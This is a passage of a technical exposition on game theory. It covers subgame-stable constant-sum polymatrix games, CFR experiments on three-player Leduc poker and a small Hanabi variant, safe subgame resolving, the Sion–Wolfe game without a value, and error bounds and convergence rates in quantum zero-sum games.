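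MacQueen and Wright find a value of γ by solving one linear program for each action of each player in each pairwise game. Each program finds the coarse correlated equilibrium that gives the action the largest advantage in that game. Since every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, this γ can't be too small.

### From distance to γ

Subgame stability limits what players can gain in the pairwise games, but we can also describe it by distance. Take an equilibrium of the whole game and a pairwise game in which the payoffs have range R. If the two players' strategies are at a summed distance of d from their equilibrium sets in that pairwise game, its duality gap is at most Rd by the upper bound from the game with unequal stakes. Neither player can gain more than the gap, so if this holds for every equilibrium and every pair,

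γ ≤ Rd

Conversely, if two strategies form a γ-equilibrium of a pairwise game with modulus κ, their distances from that game's equilibrium sets sum to at most 2γ/κ. So the equilibria of a subgame-stable game lie near the equilibria of all its pairwise games, provided that the κ of each pairwise game isn't too small.

In Offense-Defense, player 0's only equilibrium strategy in either of the two pairwise games is to defend. If player 0 relaxes with probability ρ, its strategy is at distance ρ from equilibrium. The attackers' strategies are at distance 0, because no attacker strategy can lose to player 0. With R = β, the bound gives γ ≤ ρβ, and ρβ is exactly what each attacker could gain.

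A player's own distances also give a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the others were playing. If a strategy is at distance dⱼ from the player's equilibrium set in the game against opponent j, whose value to the player is vⱼ and whose payoffs have range Rⱼ, it earns at least

Σⱼ (vⱼ − Rⱼdⱼ)

against any opponents. The difficulty is that the player must use the same strategy in all the pairwise games, and the equilibrium strategies may be incompatible. In the chain, b should always show tails against a but mix evenly against c. No strategy is at distance 0 from both, and in every equilibrium of the chain, b could gain at least 1 in one of the two pairwise games. A polymatrix game can therefore fail to be subgame stable simply because its pairwise games require different behaviour.

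### Games that are only close to this class

Most games with three or more players are not polymatrix games. MacQueen and Wright call a game δ-constant-sum polymatrix if some constant-sum polymatrix game has the same players and actions and gives every player a payoff within δ of the true one, whatever everyone does. A linear program finds the closest such game. If there are n players, the guarantee carries over in three steps:

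1. Payoff errors of δ can make an action look up to 2δ better than it is. A coarse correlated equilibrium of the true game is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium of the approximating game up to gains of 2δ.
2. When we separate the strategies, the n players' gains in the approximating game add up to at most 2nδ. No gain is negative, so each is at most 2nδ, and the separated strategies are a 2nδ-equilibrium of that game.
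3. If the approximating game is (2nδ, γ)-subgame stable, each player loses at most (n − 1)γ there, and moving between the two games adds at most 2δ.

A player's vulnerability in the true game is then at most (n − 1)γ + 2δ. The separated strategies are also a 2(n + 1)δ-equilibrium of the true game, so the players lose little without the common history that coordinated them during training. With three players and δ = 0.01, the strategies form a 0.08-equilibrium.

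Requiring a sum of pairwise payoffs to approximate the whole game can be stricter than necessary. In a card game that MacQueen and Wright call Bad Card, a player with a bad card who stays in loses β unless both opponents fold, in which case the player wins β. One opponent's fold therefore raises the player's payoff by 2β if the other opponent also folds, and has no effect otherwise. No sum of pairwise payoffs can reproduce this, because in such a sum the effect of one opponent's action doesn't depend on the other's.

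But folding a good card is never sensible in this game, and without that option the game is exactly a constant-sum polymatrix game. MacQueen and Wright therefore prove a second version of the bound, in which the approximation and the stability need to hold only for strategies that the players could learn in self-play. This version protects a player only against opponents who also learned in self-play.

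### Leduc poker and a small version of Hanabi

MacQueen and Wright tested the second version on three-player Leduc poker, a small game with eight cards, two rounds of betting, one private card per player and one public card. They used the learning algorithm CFR+, a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which applies regret matching at every decision point of a game.

They ran CFR+ in self-play for 1,000 iterations from 900 slightly different random starting points and divided the results into 30 groups of 30. For each group, they used gradient descent on the payoffs of the pairwise games to search for a constant-sum polymatrix game that was both close to Leduc poker on these strategies and as subgame stable as possible.

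| | Smallest | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ (error of the approximation) | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.021 |
| γ (largest gain in a pairwise game) | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Bound divided by measured vulnerability | 1.89 | 2.51 | 3.05 |

With three players the bound is 2γ + 2δ, or about 0.026 at the average values, and the measured vulnerability was typically around 0.01. The theorem guarantees that the bound exceeds the measurement, since both refer to the same strategies, so the informative result is that δ and γ were so small.

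The experiment covers only opponents who learned with the same algorithm from almost the same starting point. MacQueen and Wright measured the difference between combinations of strategies by the total variation distance between the probability distributions they produce over the ways a hand can end. Within each group, the two most different combinations were only 0.21 to 0.26 apart. The group with the greatest variety was also the most vulnerable. The experiment doesn't show how much a player would lose to a worst-case pair of opponents.

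Every CFR+ run reached an ε-equilibrium of three-player Leduc poker with ε at most 0.013, and ordinary CFR reached 0.017 or better after 10,000 iterations. An earlier study by Abou Risk and Szafron had suggested that CFR fails with three players, because it found only a 0.130-equilibrium after 100 million iterations. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that six-player poker programs work because good players keep to a part of the game that is close to a subgame-stable polymatrix game, but Texas hold'em is too large for them to check this directly.

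A tiny version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, provides a contrast. Chance deals hand A or hand B. Only player 1 sees it, and then sends one of two signals. If players 2 and 3 both name the right hand, all three players earn 1, and otherwise they earn 0. Either signal can come to mean either hand. Across 30 runs of CFR, some groups of players settled on one convention and some on the other, and players from groups with different conventions misunderstood each other completely. The vulnerability was about 1, the largest possible.

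The search for a game approximating Hanabi returned δ = 0.5 and γ ≈ 0, which gives a bound of 1. (These values come from the paper's appendix, but the main text describes both as much higher than in Leduc poker.) The algorithm had set every payoff to 0.5. A game with constant payoffs is a perfectly stable polymatrix game but a poor approximation to Hanabi, so a small γ is useful only if δ is also small.

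The payoffs in Hanabi add up to 3 or 0, so it isn't a constant-sum game. Adding a fourth player who loses whatever the other three win would make it one, but the three would misunderstand each other just as before.

### Recomputing a strategy during play

In computer poker, "subgame" has a different meaning, the part of the game tree that remains after some cards and bets. A large program first computes a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint. During play, it recomputes its own strategy for the part of the tree it has reached, which is called resolving. In two-player constant-sum games, suitable methods guarantee that resolving doesn't make the program more exploitable, because anything an opponent gains is the program's loss. Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, resolved without any such guarantee.

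*Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) shows how resolving can go wrong with three players. Its example is itself a polymatrix game with constant-sum pairwise games. Player i can stay passive, which gives everyone 0, or act, which takes 1 from player j and gives it to player k. Player j can avoid the loss by withdrawing, and player k makes no choices.

If i is passive and j doesn't withdraw, no player can gain by switching. Re-solving may switch i to acting, since i earns 0 either way. Player j then loses 1 and could gain 1 by withdrawing, so the strategies are no longer an equilibrium. As in Offense-Defense and the chain, one player's change of strategy leaves that player's own payoff the same but moves payoff between the other two.

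Li and Huang measure the damage by the gap, the largest amount that any one player could gain by deviating. They prove that resolving raises it by at most the sum of four terms:

- what the resolving player could already have gained by changing strategy inside that part of the tree
- the error in the resolving player's new solution
- how much each opponent can now earn there with a best reply beyond what the blueprint promised, added over all opponents
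- a limit on how much the total payoff of all players can change

The last term is zero in constant-sum games, including poker without a rake (the fee a casino takes from each pot). In the example, the third term is 1, and it comes entirely from k, who gains, rather than from j, who is harmed. The theorem adds up the terms for all the opponents because checking only j's prospects would miss the problem.

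A program can compute the bound after resolving and keep the blueprint if the bound is too high. Li and Huang tested this on small poker games and counted an update as harmful if it raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes:

| Three-player game | Harmful updates with a standard resolving method | Updates that pass the check |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 29% | 41% |
| Leduc poker | 2% | 86% |

No harmful update passed the check. In Kuhn poker, 71% of the updates were harmless but only 41% passed, so the check also rejected many harmless ones. In the six-player version, re-solving took a median of 170 minutes, while the check took less than half a minute.

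The check tests the gap, which is what a player could gain by changing their own strategy. MacQueen and Wright study vulnerability, which is what a player could lose when the others change theirs. In two-player constant-sum games, a zero gap implies zero vulnerability. But in the Offense-Defense equilibrium in which player 0 relaxes, the gap is zero and player 0's vulnerability is 2β, so a program could pass the check perfectly and still do badly against new opponents. The check also assumes that the program resolves all the way to the end of the game. Many programs stop earlier and estimate the remaining payoffs, a case Li and Huang leave open.

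## Infinite strategy sets: games with no value and games where the linear bound fails

A two-player constant-sum game may have no value if the players have infinitely many actions. Even if it has one, strategies that lose almost nothing can be much further from equilibrium than the linear error bound for finite games would allow.

### A game without a value

In 1957 Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a simple game with no value. Two commanders each divide one unit of force between two battlefields, and the column player has another half unit stationed at the second battlefield, which can't move. The row player sends x to the first battlefield and 1 − x to the second, and the column player sends y and 1 − y. The larger force wins each battlefield, and the row player's payoff is the number of battlefields won minus the number lost, plus 1:

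| Choices | What happens | Row player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| y < x | The row player wins only the first battlefield | 1 |
| y > x + 1/2 | The row player wins only the second battlefield | 1 |
| x < y < x + 1/2 | The column player wins both | −1 |
| y = x or y = x + 1/2 | One battlefield is a tie and the column player wins the other | 0 |

The column player receives the negative of this payoff.

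The row player can secure 1/3 by sending everything to the first battlefield with probability 2/3 and everything to the second with probability 1/3:

| Column player's y | Payoff against x = 0 | Payoff against x = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Between 0 and 1/2 | −1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

No strategy secures the row player more than 1/3. Suppose the column player knows the row player's mix and replies with y = 1 with probability 2/3 and y = 1/2 − δ with probability 1/3, for some small δ > 0. The row player then averages at most 1/3 with any x outside the interval [1/2 − δ, 1/2), and at most 1 with an x inside it. The expected payoff is therefore at most 1/3 plus two thirds of the probability that the row player's mix puts on the interval. Each point of the interval eventually drops out as δ shrinks,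 so this probability falls to zero, and the column player can keep the expected payoff below any number greater than 1/3.

The column player can hold the row player to 3/7 by choosing y = 1/4 with probability 1/7, y = 1/2 with probability 2/7 and y = 1 with probability 4/7. The row player then averages 3/7 with x = 0, with x = 1 and with any x between 1/4 and 1/2, and less with every other x. No other mix does better for the column player, because a row player who knows the mix can reply with x = 0, 1/2 − δ and 1 with probabilities 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7. This reply earns at least 3/7 minus 2/7 times the probability that the column player puts on the same short interval, and that probability again falls to zero as δ shrinks.

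So the most the row player can guarantee is 1/3, and the least the column player can hold them to is 3/7. Aspect and Ewerhart (2026), in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, explain the gap as a contest to get closest to 1/2 while staying below it. There is no largest number below 1/2, so whoever moves second can always get closer. In a finite game, a player loses nothing by having to announce a mixed strategy first, but here the player loses 3/7 − 1/3 = 2/21.

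The duality gap of every pair of strategies is therefore at least 2/21, so no pair is an ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1/21.

### Where the finite proof breaks down

The proof of the minimax theorem used the duality theorem of linear programming, which applies only to finite programs. In the Sion–Wolfe game the two players' programs have infinitely many variables and inequalities, so the duality theorem does not guarantee that their optima are equal.

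One might try to avoid the problem by solving the game on finer and finer grids. If both players must choose from 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1, the value is 2/5 for every even n ≥ 4. In the only equilibrium, the row player chooses 0, 1/2 − 1/n and 1 with probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, and the column player chooses 1/2 − 1/n, 1/2 and 1 with the same probabilities.

As n grows, the last point below 1/2 approaches 1/2, so both players' limiting mixes use 1/2 in place of that point. The payoffs jump at 1/2, so the limit of the equilibria isn't an equilibrium. The row player could get 3/5 against the column player's limiting mix by always choosing 0, and the column player could hold the row player's limiting mix to 1/5 by always choosing 1.

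The value also depends on the grid. If n is odd, no two grid points are exactly 1/2 apart, so the second battlefield has no ties unless one changes the payoffs to restore them.

| Grid | Value |
|---|---|
| Even n | 2/5 |
| Odd n, original payoffs | 3/7 |
| Odd n, ties restored evenly | 2/5 |
| Odd n, ties restored in the column player's favour | 1/3 |
| Odd n, ties restored in the row player's favour | 1/2 |

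The last value lies outside the range from 1/3 to 3/7, so a fine grid doesn't even give a bound on what the players can guarantee in the original game.

The absence of a value depends on the column player's head start being exactly half a unit. Aspect and Ewerhart show that the game has value 1/3 if the head start is slightly larger and 1/2 if it is slightly smaller. The payoffs still jump at ties in these games, so jumps don't always prevent a value.

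### Choosing a number "just below" 1/2

Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, enlarge the set of mixed strategies to handle such examples. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, meaning that the probability that one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. If this has to hold only for finitely many events, a player can put probability 1/5 on every interval from 1/2 − δ to 1/2, however short, without putting any on a particular number. With these strategies, every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium.

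The drawback is that two mixes no longer determine a payoff. If both players choose a number "just below" 1/2, someone has to specify who is closer. Khan and colleagues find an equilibrium that pays the row player 2/5 if the players can get equally close, and one that pays 1/3 if the column player can get closer. They conclude that the idea that a zero-sum game should have just one value is a preconception. The proof that all equilibria pay the same fails here because it uses the payoff of a strategy from one equilibrium against a strategy from another, which can be undefined.

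A game that Abraham Wald described in 1945 shows this more simply. Each player names a positive integer, and the player with the larger one wins 1 from the other. Any ordinary mixed strategy puts nearly all its probability below some number, so an opponent who knows the strategy can win almost every time by naming that number. The row player can guarantee only −1, and the column player can't hold them below 1. With the enlarged strategies, the equilibria that are limits of equilibria on finite sets give the row player a payoff of 1, 0 or −1, depending on which player, if either, can name the larger integer in the finite games. Such an equilibrium describes what happens if one player has that advantage, but it doesn't give either player a strategy that guarantees the payoff against every opponent.

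### Conditions that guarantee a value

In Wald's game players can choose arbitrarily large numbers, and in the Sion–Wolfe game the payoff jumps. Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that a game has an equilibrium in ordinary mixed strategies under two conditions that rule out these problems: each player's set of actions is compact (on a line or in a plane, this means bounded and including its edges), and the payoff is continuous. Jean Ville had proved this in 1938 for two players who each choose a number from an interval.

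A game still has a value if the payoff is only upper semicontinuous, which means that it may jump up at a limit but not down. The row player then has a strategy that guarantees the value, but the column player may only be able to get arbitrarily close to it. The same holds with the players swapped if the payoff may jump down but not up. Changing the payoff for ties can make the Sion–Wolfe payoff satisfy either condition. If the row player gets 1 for every tie, the row player always wins by sending everything to the first battlefield, and the value is 1. If the row player gets −1 for every tie, the value is 0. The row player then sends everything to one battlefield chosen by a fair coin, and the column player chooses y = 1/2 or y = 1 with equal probability.

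Other theorems apply to strategy sets that are already convex. Ky Fan proved in 1952 that continuous games on compact convex sets have a value if the payoff is linear in each player's strategy, even when the sets have infinitely many dimensions. Sion's theorem of 1958 requires only one of the two convex sets to be compact. It applies when the payoff is concave and upper semicontinuous in the row player's strategy, and convex and lower semicontinuous in the column player's, though weaker forms of concavity and convexity are enough. *A differential game with a blind player* (2010) applies Sion's theorem to a game in which two players steer a moving system and one of them can't observe it. The players choose random plans, so the payoff is linear and continuous in each player's strategy.

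If the payoff is linear and continuous in each strategy and the strategy sets are compact and convex, the equilibrium sets X* and Y* are also compact and convex. Linear conditions define X*, as in a finite game, but there are now infinitely many, one for each y. The strategy set itself may also have a curved boundary, so X* need not be a polytope. All equilibria still have the same payoff and are interchangeable.

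### A point in a disc

Suppose that a player picks a point in a disc of radius 1, and an opponent who has no choices pays the player the point's first coordinate. The best point is (1, 0), which earns 1. The game is as well behaved as possible: the payoff is linear, the disc is compact and convex, and the equilibrium is unique. But consider two ways of moving a distance of 0.1 from the best point:

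| Direction | Loss |
|---|---|
| Straight towards the centre | 0.1 |
| Along the rim | 0.005 |

On the rim, the loss is exactly half the square of the Euclidean distance from the best point, because the rim is at right angles to the direction that matters. Everywhere else in the disc, it is more than this. So a power law replaces the error bound:

distance² ≤ 2 × exploitability

In the disc, the ratio of exploitability to distance can be as small as half the distance, so it has no positive lower bound and the modulus κ doesn't exist. Cutting the exploitability by a factor of 100 cuts the guaranteed upper bound on the distance by a factor of 100 in a finite game, but only by a factor of 10 in the disc.

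Requiring a continuous payoff doesn't restore the linear bound, since the payoff here is already linear. The bound fails because the disc has no flat sides. If we replace the disc with a regular polygon with n corners on the rim, one of them at (1, 0), the bound holds with κ = sin(π/n) in Euclidean distance, which is 0.5 for a hexagon, 0.031 for 100 sides and 0.0003 for 10,000 sides. The proof of the error bound for finite games used the smallest ratio of exploitability to distance among finitely many corners. In a disc, every point of the rim counts as a corner, and the ratios get arbitrarily close to zero.

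The linear bound still holds on a set with a curved edge if the equilibrium is far from the edge. Suppose the players pick points p and q in the disc, and the row player's payoff is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂. If both players stay on the horizontal diameter, this is matching pennies, with the ends of the diameter as heads and tails. The column player's best reply to p is the point on the rim in the opposite direction, so the exploitability of p is its distance from the centre. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose the centre, and the linear bound holds with κ = 1.

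### Quantum zero-sum games

These two disc games are small versions of the two cases in quantum games. In a quantum zero-sum game, each player prepares a quantum system, and a referee measures both systems together and pays the players according to the result. A player's strategy is a density matrix, which describes the state of the system and has non-negative eigenvalues that add up to 1, like probabilities. If both players use only diagonal matrices, the game is an ordinary finite game. Every quantum zero-sum game has a value, because the expected payoff is linear in each player's density matrix and the set of density matrices is compact and convex.

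The density matrices of a qubit, the simplest quantum system, correspond to the points of a ball of radius 1, and a slice through the centre of the ball is a disc. The matrices with full rank, meaning no zero eigenvalue, lie strictly inside the ball, and the others lie on its surface.

Su, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2025), in *Breaking 1/ε Barrier in Quantum Zero-Sum Games*, prove that the linear bound holds if some equilibrium has full rank for both players. Other equilibria may lie on the surface. In terms of the disc, the argument runs as follows:

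1. Let x̄ and ȳ form an equilibrium with both points strictly inside the disc. The row player's payoff against ȳ is linear in x and has its maximum at x̄. A linear function can have a maximum in the interior only if it is constant, so every x earns exactly v against ȳ. Similarly, every y holds x̄ to exactly v.
2. Take any x. Its payoff minus v is linear in y and zero at ȳ, so if it is positive on one side of ȳ, it is negative on the other. Because ȳ isn't on the rim, the column player can move some distance in either direction. The exploitability of x is therefore at least a fixed share of the largest amount by which its payoff differs from v.
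3. So X* consists of the points of the disc that earn exactly v against every y. These conditions are linear equations. The distance from x to the nearest solution is at most a constant times the amount by which x violates them.
4. That solution may lie slightly outside the disc. Mixing it with x̄, which also solves the equations, brings it back inside, and the distance this adds is proportional to how far outside it was.

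In a finite game the linear bound holds because the strategy sets have flat boundaries, while here it holds because the equilibrium is in the interior. The constant gets worse as the equilibrium approaches the boundary. The equilibrium's smallest eigenvalue has a role like that of the smallest equilibrium probability α in a finite game.

For games without such an equilibrium, Su and colleagues prove a weaker, Hölder bound. There are a whole number q and a constant K, both depending on the game, such that

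distanceᑫ ≤ K × duality gap

Polynomial equations and inequalities describe both the set of density matrices and the duality gap. The Łojasiewicz inequality, a theorem about such functions, therefore gives some finite q, but not how large it is. For other curved sets, even a power law may fail. For example, the payoff could be a point's height, with the edge of the strategy set near the highest point e^(−1/b²) lower at a horizontal distance of b. A player on the edge at b = 0.1 would then lose only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ compared with the highest point.

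The first two versions of the paper claimed the linear bound for every quantum game. The same researchers then found counterexamples with one qubit per player and corrected the theorem. It is still open whether a full-rank equilibrium is necessary for the linear bound.

### Squares and cubes

One player in a counterexample from Su, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), *Average-and Last-Iterate Lower Bounds for Optimistic Matrix Mirror-Prox*, is in the same position as the player who is paid the first coordinate. The referee tests whether each player's qubit is in a particular state, and this player wants to make it less likely that both are. The player's only equilibrium strategy is the point on the surface of the ball for which the test never finds the qubit in that state. At any other surface point, the squared distance to this strategy is exactly twice the duality gap. The opponent's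 equilibrium set is the entire ball, which isn't a polytope.

The exponent can be larger if both players have curved strategy sets. Let E be the point (1, 0) on the rim of the disc, and suppose the row player chooses a point x in the disc and the column player a point y. The row player wins twice the area of the triangle with corners E, x and y if going from E to x to y is anticlockwise, and loses that amount if it is clockwise. Either player can guarantee 0 by choosing E, and this is the only equilibrium strategy for each of them.

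If the row player moves 0.1 anticlockwise along the rim from E to x, the column player can win only by choosing a point in the sliver of disc between the rim and the straight line joining E and x. The triangle formed by E, x and that point has a base of about 0.1 and a height of at most about 0.1²/8, so the row player loses only about 0.1³/8, or 0.000125. Moving the same distance clockwise would lose about 0.2, because nearly the whole disc would then be on the column player's winning side. If the disc were a polygon, there would be no sliver, and every point on the edge running anticlockwise from E would be an equilibrium strategy. Su and colleagues found a one-qubit game in which, as the players learn, the duality gap also shrinks as the cube of the distance, so q must be at least 3 in that game.

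### How long it takes to approach equilibrium

Because of the linear bound, optimistic gradient play approaches equilibrium at a geometric rate in finite games. Each additional digit of accuracy takes about the same number of rounds. Su and colleagues show that the same proof works for quantum games with a full-rank equilibrium.

In the game with the cubic relation, each additional digit of accuracy in the equilibrium strategies takes ten times as many rounds as the previous one. With step size η, the Euclidean distance between the players' density matrices and the equilibrium after t rounds is about 4/(ηt), and the duality gap is about 4/(η³t³). At the largest step size the theorem allows, 1/8, the distance reaches 0.001 after about 32,000 rounds and 0.0001 after about 320,000. The gap is already about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ after 32,000 rounds, so the curvature slows convergence to the equilibrium itself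 but not the reduction of the gap.

The slowdown also occurs, to a lesser degree, in the game with the squared relation. If the first player starts on the surface with a duality gap of one millionth, and the second starts at the point that puts no pressure on the first, the gap stays above half its initial size for at least 4,000 rounds at the same step size. The second player has almost nothing to gain, so the pressure builds slowly, and it pushes the first player almost at right angles to the surface instead of along it.

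Multiplicative weights also has an optimistic version for density matrices. In another one-qubit game, whose only equilibrium is on the surface, this method brings one player's state to the surface exponentially fast, but the state then moves along the surface towards the equilibrium at a rate of only 1/t. The duality gap falls as 1/t², and changing the step size doesn't help.

Curvature may matter less in typical games. Su and colleagues ran optimistic gradient play on 150 random games, 50 each with one, two and three qubits per player. The duality gap fell quickly at every size, even though they hadn't chosen the games to have a full-rank equilibrium. But they didn't check which games had one, and they measured the gap rather than the distance to equilibrium. Nobody has calculated how likely a random quantum game is to have a full-rank equilibrium.
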